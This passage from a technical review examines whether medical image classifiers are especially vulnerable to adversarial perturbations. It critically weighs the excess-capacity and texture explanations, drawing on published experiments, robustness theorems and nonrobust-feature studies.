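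With perturbations limited to 1/255, Ma's three main models kept less accuracy than the undefended ImageNet networks tested by Benz's group. All four of Dong's classifiers kept more than those networks, even under a stronger attack. Dong's survey still repeats the claim that attacks can affect medical images more severely than natural ones, but its benchmark includes no photograph classifier.

In white-box tests, undefended diagnostic networks usually lose most of their accuracy under perturbations of a few grey levels, and so do undefended photograph classifiers. The claim that medical models are unusually fragile also requires them to form a group with a typical radius below that of photograph models, but the measured radii don't fit that pattern. A sound account of medical fragility would have to predict which medical models fail first and explain why a skin classifier's robustness can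 change about fourfold when its developers divide the same diagnoses into more classes.

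## Are medical classifiers fragile because the networks are too large for the task?

Developers of medical classifiers often use a larger network than the diagnosis needs, but there is little evidence that the extra size makes the classifier fragile. Ma and colleagues, who emphasised this explanation most, tested only one size of network. A later experiment compared five networks and found the shallowest far more robust, although it probably had more weights than some of the others. Theory and most experiments on photographs and digits suggest that larger networks are more robust.

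### The argument from excess capacity

An ImageNet classifier has to sort images into a thousand categories, while a retinal screening model only has to sort them into two. Most developers nevertheless adapt an ImageNet classifier for screening, removing very little of the network. Ma's group, for example, fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights. They replaced its thousand-output final layer, which has about 2 million of those weights, with a 128-unit layer that has about 260,000.

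The group then examined the output of one layer of the fine-tuned networks for a handful of images. This layer, "res3a", is about a quarter of the way through the network and turns each image into 512 small maps, each marking where one kind of pattern occurs. They averaged the maps into a single picture per image, and found complex shapes for photographs and simple ones for medical images. They inferred that the medical network learns only simple patterns, which do not require a complex deep network, and blamed the unused capacity for the sharp loss around each image.

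The averaged maps are weak support for this argument. An average of 512 maps can look plain even if the individual maps are detailed. A chest X-ray has fewer edges and objects than a street scene, so the original ImageNet network might produce plainer maps for it without any medical training. Passing the medical images through that network would have shown whether medical training made the maps plainer. The layers up to res3a hold only about 600,000 weights, under 3% of the total, so the maps are little evidence of what the rest of the network does.

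Ma and colleagues do not explain how spare weights would produce a steep loss, but a linear scorer shows one way it could happen. If a scorer with 150,528 weights learns from 75,397 retinal images, each training step shifts the weights by some combination of those images, so the weights never move in at least 75,131 independent directions. Any starting values in those directions remain after training. They don't change the score of any training image, so they cause no training errors, but an attacker can build a perturbation that exploits them. Starting all the weights at zero, or penalising large weights during training, removes the problem, so spare capacity makes this kind of fragility possible but not inevitable.

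If excess weights were the main cause, the most oversized models should be the easiest to fool. ResNet-50 has about 25 weights for each of ImageNet's roughly one million training photographs. The versions Ma's group fine-tuned had about 315 weights per retinal image, 450 per X-ray and 1,290 per skin image. The skin model, the most oversized of the three, withstood FGSM far better than the other two. This is only modest evidence against blaming network size, because the skin test set is small and the iterative attacks broke all three models.

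The digit classifier tested by Joel's group is a clearer counterexample. It used a VGG16 network with an estimated 21 million weights on a far easier task than any diagnosis, yet it kept nearly all its accuracy under PGD. Digits are easy to defend for other reasons, but an oversized network on a simple task evidently need not be fragile.

### Small networks diagnose almost as well

The premise that diagnostic networks are larger than they need to be has good support. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, compared ResNet-50 and Inception v3 with a family of small networks that they designed themselves. They called the family CBR because each network repeats a convolution (a filter that slides over the image), a batch normalisation (a rescaling of the results) and a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero). The main task was to detect diabetic retinopathy in 587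 × 587 retinal photographs, with about 250,000 training images. These are the results with ImageNet pretraining, averaged over three runs:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Retina AUC (%) | ImageNet top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.7 | 92.0 |
| Inception v3 | 22.9 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8 | 75.1 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.8 | 67.6 |
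| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8 | 73.5 |

The small networks have much lower top-5 accuracy than ResNet-50, meaning that the true class of a photograph is less often among their five best guesses. On the retinal task, however, CBR-Tiny scores less than one point of AUC below ResNet-50 with a twentieth of its weights. On chest X-rays, CBR-Tiny scores within one point of ResNet-50 for all five findings, higher on some and lower on others.

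Raghu and colleagues also compared each network's internal features before and after training. The lower layers of ResNet-50 changed much less than those of the small networks, even when training began from random weights. They took this as a sign that the large network had more capacity than it used for the task. When they halved the width of ResNet-50's upper layers, which contain most of its weights, the smaller version performed as well as the full network.

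Size still helped in one setting. With pretraining and only 5,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 94.6%, compared with 93.9% for the smaller CBR-LargeT. Without pretraining, ResNet-50 did worse than CBR-LargeT, at 92.2% compared with 93.6%.

These experiments measured diagnostic performance and training speed, not resistance to attack. Robust diagnosis can require a larger network than accurate diagnosis does, because a robust classifier must give the same answer on every slightly altered copy of an image.

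### Five networks under one attack

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between network size and fragility by comparing CBR-LargeT, which has five convolutional layers, with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. The networks learned three tasks at 224 × 224 pixels: telling pneumonia from normal lungs in 5,863 chest X-rays, telling melanoma from other skin lesions in about 17,800 images, and sorting 84,495 OCT scans into four classes. OCT (optical coherence tomography) uses light to take cross-sections of the retina. The researchers trained every network from random weights and repeated the training on ten random splits of each dataset.

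They attacked about 150 test images per class with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, each step a tenth of the budget. Both attacks aimed at the class that the model considered least likely, which makes the attacker's task harder only on the OCT scans, with their four classes. The budgets are evidently in 255ths, since the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the group tested budgets up to 10. The table gives means and standard deviations:

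| Accuracy (%) | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, no attack | 96.43 ± 1.84 | 97.43 ± 1.01 | 97.46 ± 1.24 | 97.41 ± 0.98 | 96.90 ± 1.26 |
| X-ray, FGSM, 1/255 | 88.83 ± 2.14 | 24.63 ± 11.12 | 15.13 ± 10.68 | 5.77 ± 3.30 | 9.37 ± 5.82 |
| X-ray, PGD, 1/255 | 88.37 ± 2.31 | 15.07 ± 9.95 | 7.10 ± 9.26 | 0.43 ± 0.62 | 0.83 ± 1.23 |
| Skin, no attack | 96.40 ± 0.95 | 95.53 ± 1.02 | 95.03 ± 1.16 | 95.07 ± 1.48 | 95.20 ± 0.85 |
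| Skin, FGSM, 0.1/255 | 92.80 ± 1.48 | 66.30 ± 12.37 | 49.37 ± 5.70 | 53.23 ± 13.13 | 49.10 ± 7.28 |
| Skin, PGD, 0.1/255 | 92.63 ± 1.66 | 53.30 ± 10.61 | 38.17 ± 7.74 | 41.83 ± 15.77 | 43.63 ± 14.91 |
| OCT, no attack | 96.30 ± 0.67 | 95.53 ± 1.08 | 95.03 ± 0.81 | 95.07 ± 1.05 | 95.20 ± 2.71 |
| OCT, FGSM, 2/255 | 88.58 ± 2.12 | 63.85 ± 6.56 | 63.00 ± 3.92 | 67.88 ± 3.94 | 68.65 ± 5.36 |
| OCT, PGD, 2/255 | 78.35 ± 10.70 | 55.85 ± 8.60 | 35.23 ± 9.30 | 37.98 ± 8.23 | 36.13 ± 11.56 |

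On all three tasks, CBR-LargeT was far more robust than any of the ResNets, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that robustness falls as complexity rises, and they advised practitioners who cannot defend their models to choose the smallest network that diagnoses well enough.

### Was the most robust network the smallest?

CBR-LargeT has the fewest layers, but it probably doesn't have the fewest weights. Raghu and colleagues count 8.5 million weights in it, most of them in the last layer of 7 × 7 filters. Rodriguez and colleagues report neither the number of weights nor the width of their ResNets, so the comparison requires an estimate.

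The four depths (8, 20, 32 and 50 layers) suggest that the networks follow the ResNet design for CIFAR-10. That design has three stages of n blocks, with two layers per block plus one layer at each end, for a total of 6n + 2 layers. The four depths correspond to n = 1, 3, 5 and 8. The standard CIFAR-10 design has 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages. A version four times as wide would start with 64 filters, as the ImageNet ResNets do.

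| Network | Weights with 16, 32, 64 filters | Weights with 64, 128, 256 filters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 0.07 million | 1.2 million |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 4.3 million |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 7.4 million |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 million | 12.0 million |
| CBR-LargeT, for comparison | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |

The 50-layer network may instead be the usual ImageNet ResNet-50, which has about 23.6 million weights and a different kind of block. On any of these readings, CBR-LargeT has more weights than ResNet-8, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. With the standard CIFAR-10 widths, it is more than ten times the size of the largest ResNet. The experiment therefore can't show that having too many weights makes medical networks fragile, because the most robust network was either the largest or the second largest.

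The experiment does show that something about CBR-LargeT's design matters. Under PGD on X-rays, CBR-LargeT is 88% accurate and ResNet-8 is 15% accurate, a bigger gap than between any two ResNets, although CBR-LargeT has five layers and ResNet-8 has only eight. CBR-LargeT also has larger filters than ResNets normally use, max-pooling after every convolution, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and no shortcut connections between layers. Any of these could account for the difference. Attacking CBR-Small and CBR-Tiny as well would have varied the number of weights eightfold while changing the design much less.

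Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the gap to how each network separates the classes. They reduced the last layer's features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data, and saw that ResNet-50's images lay closer to the boundary. But t-SNE does not preserve distances, and the boundary in the drawings came from a separate nearest-neighbour classifier they fitted to the two-dimensional points. The drawings are therefore poor evidence about distances in the network itself.

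### How firm are the differences?

Results varied widely between training runs. Under PGD on skin images, the standard deviation was 15.77 points for ResNet-32 and 14.91 for ResNet-50, so the mean of ten runs is uncertain by about 5 points for each network. CBR-LargeT's lead is much too large to be explained by this variation. On X-rays and OCT scans, ResNet-8's lead over ResNet-50 is more than four times the uncertainty in the difference, but on skin images it is less than twice the uncertainty.

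The three deeper ResNets have no consistent order of fragility. On skin images, accuracy under PGD rises with depth, from 38.17% to 41.83% to 43.63%, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The 32-layer network is the most fragile on X-rays, and the 20-layer network is the most fragile on OCT scans. Under FGSM on OCT scans, ResNet-50 does better than ResNet-8. Any effect of depth seems to level off by about 20 layers.

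For each dataset, Rodriguez and colleagues also chose to report results at the ε with the widest gap in robust accuracy between the most and least robust networks. This gap can be large even if the networks' radii differ only moderately. Suppose one model's radii all lie between 0.4/255 and 0.6/255, and another's between 1.2/255 and 1.6/255. At ε = 1/255, the gap in robust accuracy is 100 points, although the typical radius differs less than threefold. The chosen ε also differs twentyfold between skin images and OCT scans, so the table can't be used to rank the three tasks by fragility.

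One pair of rows may also contain a copying error, because the four ResNets' clean accuracies on skin images match those on OCT scans to two decimals, although the standard deviations differ.

CBR-LargeT's high scores depend most on the strength of the attack. Going from one FGSM step to twenty PGD steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.46 points on X-rays and 0.17 on skin images. That could mean that its loss really does rise in a nearly straight line, or that the attack followed poor gradients. One common cause of poor gradients does not apply here. For a two-class model with true class y and target t, the gradient of the targeted loss is

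$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = (1 - p_t)\,\nabla_x(z_y - z_t)$$

When the model gives the true class a probability near 1, p_t is near 0 and the first factor is near 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish as it can in an untargeted attack.

Other failures remain possible, and the group did not run the CW attack or AutoAttack. The choice of attack can reverse a conclusion about network size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found in experiments that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to CW.

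### Adversarial training changes the order

Rodriguez and colleagues then retrained the four ResNets on PGD examples, beginning from the weights they had already learned. They left out CBR-LargeT. The table gives the results at the budgets they highlight:

| Accuracy (%) after adversarial training | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, no attack | 94.01 | 88.27 | 84.92 | 89.90 |
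| X-ray, PGD, 10/255 | 82.14 | 74.05 | 72.96 | 61.11 |
| Skin, no attack | 88.14 | 89.56 | 88.02 | 89.64 |
| Skin, PGD, 1/255 | 82.37 | 74.49 | 80.01 | 74.92 |
| OCT, no attack | 78.12 | 71.01 | 62.77 | 88.67 |
| OCT, PGD, 4/255 | 47.28 | 62.56 | 57.06 | 67.95 |

All the networks became far more robust but lost some clean accuracy. ResNet-8 remained the most robust on X-rays and skin images, but on OCT scans it was the most fragile, and ResNet-50 was the most accurate with and without an attack. The group concluded that the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust, but that the smallest network will be the most robust if clean accuracies are similar. The OCT results only partly fit this rule, since ResNet-8 was more accurate than ResNet-20 on clean scans but less accurate under attack.

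The group gives no standard deviations for these results, so gaps of a few points mean little. The training attack was also weak. It took seven steps on X-rays and five steps of ε/10 on skin images and OCT scans, where it could therefore move a pixel by at most half the budget from its random starting point. Larger networks might have gained more from training against a stronger attack, as they did in the best-known study of adversarial training.

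### What Mądry and colleagues found about capacity

That study is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which both sides of the argument about medical models cite. Ma and colleagues cite it for the statement that a sharp loss usually comes from using an over-complex network on a simple task. Rodriguez and colleagues cite it for the view that capacity is crucial to robustness, but they contradict that view for medical images.

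The second reading fits the experiments much better. For MNIST, Mądry's group started with a network with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and kept doubling its size. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet with one ten times as wide. They trained each network separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples.

With clean training, larger networks were more robust to single-step perturbations, especially small ones. With PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks fitted the PGD examples increasingly well. Mądry and colleagues explain that a simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, but separating the small boxes of allowed perturbations around those points can require a much more complicated one.

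These results do not support the claim that excess size sharpens the loss, but they also don't show that size alone protects a network trained only on clean images. The finding for clean training covers only one-step attacks, and an ordinary MNIST network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM, a one-step attack, at ε = 0.3.

The number of weights is a poor guide to fragility when comparing different families of networks. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of weights, was about as vulnerable to attacks as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 megabytes. The paper warns against comparing capacity across different designs, and CBR-LargeT and the ResNets differ in design.

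### A theorem in favour of larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions a model must be very large to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. A model with a low Lipschitz constant cannot change its output much when the input changes slightly. For n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p weights, the law is

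$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\eta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here σ² is the label noise, the variation in the labels that no model could predict from the input, and η is how far the training error falls below that noise. Ω̃ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about as many weights as training examples can fit the data, but only with a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Keeping the constant small takes about nd weights.

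The proof counts how many functions a model can represent. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions by which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has little chance of matching n random yes-or-no labels, at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the model can represent N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

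$$N\,e^{-nd/L^2} = e^{\,\log N - nd/L^2}$$

This stays tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². Since log N is roughly proportional to the number of weights, a smooth fit needs many weights.

For a fixed network, the lower bound grows with the square root of the number of training images. Other things being equal, a ResNet-50 trained on 75,397 retinal images has a bound about a quarter as high as one trained on a million photographs. Under this law, the medical network could therefore be smoother because it has more weights per image, which is the opposite of what the argument from excess capacity implies.

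Bubeck and Sellke guess, in a passage they call "highly speculative", that real images behave as if they had about one dimension for every hundred input values. If so, a smooth fit to the retinal images would take about 113 million weights, nearly five times as many as ResNet-50 has. ResNet-50 would then be too small to be robust, even though it is larger than diagnosis requires.

This calculation needs caution because the theorem covers regression rather than classification and measures perturbations by Euclidean length rather than the L∞ norm. It also sets only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so a large network can still be as steep as a small one. Medical images may not satisfy isoperimetry either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without this assumption the bound falls to order η√(n/p), with no dependence on d. Any network with many more weights than training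 images, including all the medical ResNet-50s, could then in principle be smooth.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers. The Lipschitz constant of the scores is a poor measure for a classifier, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the answers the same but makes the constant ten times larger. They used class stability S, the average distance from an image to the nearest input with a different answer, which is the average robustness radius in Euclidean length. Up to constants, a classifier that fits its training data to an error η below the best achievable must satisfy

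$$S(f) \lesssim \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

when p is at least n and d is large. High stability again requires p to be of order nd.

Von Berg and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks and fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide. They trained the networks to at least 99% training accuracy and left out the narrowest eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which fell short. Stability grew with width and then levelled off. The group estimated each distance by increasing the size of an attack until the network's answer changed, so a weak attack would make the estimates too large. The fully connected networks also classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they are very different from a working diagnostic model. The theorem shows that size is necessary for stability,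 but the group leaves open whether it is sufficient.

### Width, depth and training method

In experiments that varied width within one design, wider networks were mostly more robust, apart from the contrary result under CW. Those experiments used digits and small photographs, however, and the only direct evidence about medical networks concerns depth and overall design. With ordinary training, ResNet-8 was more robust than deeper ResNets, but adversarial training reversed the order in one of three tasks.

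Small size alone does not protect medical networks. ZACH-ViT, a transformer with fewer than a million weights, lost nearly all of its score on retinal scans under PGD. The model was already weak before the attack, but following the advice to choose the smallest adequate network does not guarantee robustness.

Ma's group started from ImageNet weights and Rodriguez's group started from random ones, so the later experiment tests the earlier claim only indirectly. The effect of pretraining may also depend on network size. Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining affected the features of large networks more than those of small ones, so a fine-tuned ResNet-50 might inherit some of its weaknesses from the ImageNet model.

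Even if excess size were proven to make medical models more fragile, that alone would not explain a gap between them and models trained on photographs. The standard ImageNet ResNet-50 has about a thirteenth as many weights per training image as the retinal model, yet it still lost nearly all its accuracy to untargeted PGD at 1/255.

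## Do the textures of medical images make them easier to attack?

Fine texture may make some medical images easier to attack, but the direct evidence is a handful of gradient pictures, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on a whole medical dataset. Later experiments show that medical classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. Photograph classifiers also do this, to a similar degree as far as the published numbers can be compared.

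### The argument and its evidence

Ma and colleagues suggest that the rich textures of biological tissue sometimes cause a network to respond strongly to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. If the output depends on many pixels, an attacker can change each one slightly, and the effects add up.

Their evidence comes from saliency maps, which show the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, so the most influential pixels stand out. They compared maps of several ImageNet photographs and several medical images, and saw much larger regions of high gradient in some of the medical ones. They did not measure these regions or make maps for a whole test set, so the maps can't show how common the difference is.

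Ma's group also concedes that texture "only provides a partial answer", because some natural images have complex textures too. Fur, gravel and leaves are examples. Liu restates the argument without this concession and attributes the fragility to the "complexity and high frequency" of features in medical images generally. High frequency means that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, which Ma's group did not measure.

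The most textured kinds of medical image are not consistently the easiest to attack, which suggests that texture is not the main cause. Kovalev and Voynov found that attack success rose less steeply for tissue slides, which are almost pure texture, than for chest X-rays. Ma and colleagues found that FGSM did far more damage to the X-ray model than to the skin model. Wasserman found the reverse with an undefended ResNet-50. The skin model was worse than random guessing at ε = 0.005, while the retina model had lost only 3% at 0.01 and the X-ray model was more robust still. The retina and X-ray results look too good for undefended networks, so the attack may have failed on them.

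### What a saliency map leaves out

A large bright region does not by itself make an image easy to attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show which property of the gradient matters. For a small L∞ budget, the arithmetic is that of the linear scorer, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

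$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \right| = \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_1$$

Suppose that 5% of an image's 150,528 input values have a gradient of 0.02 and the rest have none. The sum is about 150. If 50% of the values have a gradient of 0.002 instead, the bright region of the saliency map is ten times larger, but the sum and the damage are the same. Spreading the gradient evenly over ten times as many values helps the attacker if its Euclidean length stays the same, because that multiplies the sum by √10, or about 3.2. The texture argument needs something like this constant length, and a saliency map does not show whether the length or the sum stayed the same.

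The maps can also mislead because researchers often rescale each one to run from 0 to 1, which hides the difference between a steep gradient and a shallow one. If Ma's group did this, a medical image with a large bright region could have a smaller total gradient than a photograph with a small bright region.

The model's confidence also affects the loss gradient, which shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1. If the scores for two images are equally sensitive to pixel changes, but the model gives the true class a probability of 90% for one and 99.9% for the other, the loss gradient is a hundred times larger for the first.

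### A measurement that would test the argument

A proper test would sum the absolute values of the loss gradient for every image in a medical test set and a photograph test set, using networks of the same design and input size. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) also compares the vulnerability of images by their loss gradients, and explains that the right norm depends on the attack. The sum of absolute values suits an L∞ attack, and the Euclidean length suits an L2 attack.

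Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made this measurement on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Mean summed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99 | 39.98 | 34.96 | 56.82 |
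| Swin-B (a transformer) | Ordinary | 84.84 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86 | 59.25 | 56.16 | 37.42 |

Adversarially trained models have a gradient sum 50 to 100 times smaller than ordinarily trained ones. The group also showed that reducing the sum directly makes a model more robust. They trained a Swin-B on clean photographs with a penalty on the summed gradient, and it kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% after adversarial training and zero after ordinary training.

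The measure is too coarse to rank models that differ only slightly in robustness. The ordinary Swin-B has a larger mean gradient than the ordinary ResNet-50, yet it kept slightly more accuracy under PGD. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee robustness. The few photographs that the ordinary ResNet-50 still classified correctly under PGD had a mean gradient sum of only 0.030, but it misclassified those too under AutoAttack. The model was probably so confident about them that the loss was nearly flat. The gradient of the difference between two class scores would avoid this problem.

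No comparable measurement over whole medical test sets seems to exist. The closest result is from Yao and colleagues, who found that attacks shift the internal features of medical models further than those of natural-image models, but this is a different quantity and is not evidence about texture.

The comparison would have to control for the training as well as the images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in common network designs at the start of training, the summed gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of the design. They also found that continuing to train after the loss reached its minimum could improve test accuracy slightly but severely damaged robustness. Ma and colleagues trained their medical networks for 300 passes through the data, so long training could have steepened the networks' gradients regardless of the images' texture.

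### One image, two different maps

A saliency map depends on the network as well as the image. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), the maps of an ordinarily trained model are noisy and match the lesion poorly. Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbation budgets of 0.5, 2 and 4 made the maps follow the lesion more closely, although a budget of 9 added some noise. The lesion and its texture were the same throughout, so texture cannot be the only reason for a noisy map.

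Networks trained on photographs show the same pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found noise-like gradients in ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, and gradients that follow the edges of objects in robust ones. Strong gradients far from the lesion may therefore result from ordinary training on any kind of image. The location of the gradients does seem to matter, however. When the group trained a network to concentrate its gradients on image edges, without penalising their size, it became considerably more robust. Texture could contribute to fragility if it draws gradients away from edges, but that remains a guess for medical images.

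The pixels the network relies on may also be more relevant to the diagnosis than Ma and colleagues suppose. Wasserman enlarged the perturbations for a sample of images and found dense rings around skin lesions and dark blotches on retinas. The blotches resembled haemorrhages and cotton-wool spots, which are signs of diabetic retinopathy. This is weak evidence because the sample was selected, but it suggests that some attacks imitate disease.

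### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

The texture argument assumes that networks respond to fine detail that a human would ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a related idea an exact form. A feature, f, turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

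$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is nonrobust. Suppose X-rays of diseased lungs contain a faint ripple of half a grey level and X-rays of healthy lungs contain the opposite ripple. A network could diagnose perfectly from the ripple, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by one grey level could turn either ripple into the other. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the network for using such a pattern.

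Mouton and colleagues tested in April 2026 whether medical networks learn nonrobust features, using an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues devised for photographs. They first trained a network on one of five MedMNIST datasets. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked a target class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to make the network predict that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class, so a doctor would see an almost unchanged image with, in most cases, the wrong diagnosis.

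Next, they trained a new network from scratch on only these altered images and tested it on clean images with the correct labels. Because the targets are random, the visible anatomy should not predict the new labels. If the new network does better than chance, it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real images of each class.

The new networks did far better than chance on all five datasets. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue-slide images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing gives 50%. Like the ordinary networks, they had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 (at most 0.04%).

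The group's adversarially trained networks, which had proved far more robust, make less use of nonrobust features. Their scores differed between the datasets:

| Balanced accuracy (%) after adversarial training | Clean images | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 76.08 | 57.45 | 76 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60 | 59.00 | 81 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75 | 64.79 | 87 |
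| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.68 | 73.85 | 88 |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slices) | 73.71 | 67.88 | 92 |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 12 points, including drops from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. The tissue slides lost the most in both respects, which fits the idea that texture encourages reliance on brittle patterns. But the datasets also differ in their classes and training-set sizes, and the chest X-rays are evidence against the idea. On PneumoniaMNIST, the network trained only on mislabelled images came within about two points of the adversarially trained one, although X-rays are not the most textured of the five image types.

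Nonrobust features also fail under ordinary damage such as blur, noise and changes of contrast. On images altered in these ways, the ordinary PathMNIST network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. On OctMNIST, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the adversarially trained network did not score higher.

### Do medical images hold more of these features than photographs?

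Mouton's group did not run the experiment on photographs, so the only comparison is with the original results of Ilyas and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10 and a restricted ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". Besides random targets, they tried fixed ones, where every image of a class gets the same wrong label. The last column gives the share of a normally trained network's advantage over chance that the network trained on randomly relabelled images recovers:

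$$\text{share} = \frac{a_{\text{relabelled}} - c}{a_{\text{original}} - c}$$

where a is accuracy on clean test images and c is the accuracy of guessing.

| Test accuracy (%) | Chance | Original training set | Random targets | Fixed targets | Share recovered, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.3 | 63.3 | 43.7 | 62 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 11 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 64.4 | 90 |
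| PathMNIST | 11 | 88.55 | 59.24 | – | 62 |

On this rough measure, nonrobust features are as useful for tissue slides as for small photographs, and less useful than for larger photographs. The results show that medical images also contain nonrobust features, but give no evidence that they contain more than photographs do.

The match between CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST is partly luck, because the experiments differ. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50 and a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, that budget changes each value by about 2.3 grey levels, whereas Mouton and colleagues allowed 4. Restricted ImageNet also has far more dogs than anything else, so its ordinary accuracy isn't equivalent to balanced accuracy. Repeating the medical experiment on CIFAR-10 with the same network and budget would be a simple control.

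Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues made a network much more robust by changing only its training images, which further supports explanations based on the images themselves. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It classified 48.20% of test images correctly under attack at a Euclidean budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% after ordinary training on the original images. Mouton's group did not run this test on medical images, but it could show how much fragility depends on what the images contain.

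### How much the relabelling experiment proves

With random targets, some of the learned signal may come from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that a perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class, and a classifier can learn from this weak signal across thousands of randomly labelled images. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten demonstrably robust features of the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images, where guessing gives 10%, but only 6.81% when the targets were fixed. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the restricted ImageNet result. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison implies.

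Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so leakage could have inflated their PathMNIST score. If the score fell by 20 points, the gap between random and fixed targets on CIFAR-10, it would still be near 40%, far above chance. Their PneumoniaMNIST score may be less affected by leakage. If the target always differed from the true class, all the labels in this two-class dataset were wrong, and a network that relied on visible anatomy would have scored below 50%. But if the target could also be the true class, leakage could have inflated this score too.

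Adversarial examples can also arise without nonrobust features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one set of weights. The near-zero accuracies of medical networks under AutoAttack don't show how many of the successful attacks exploited bugs rather than features.

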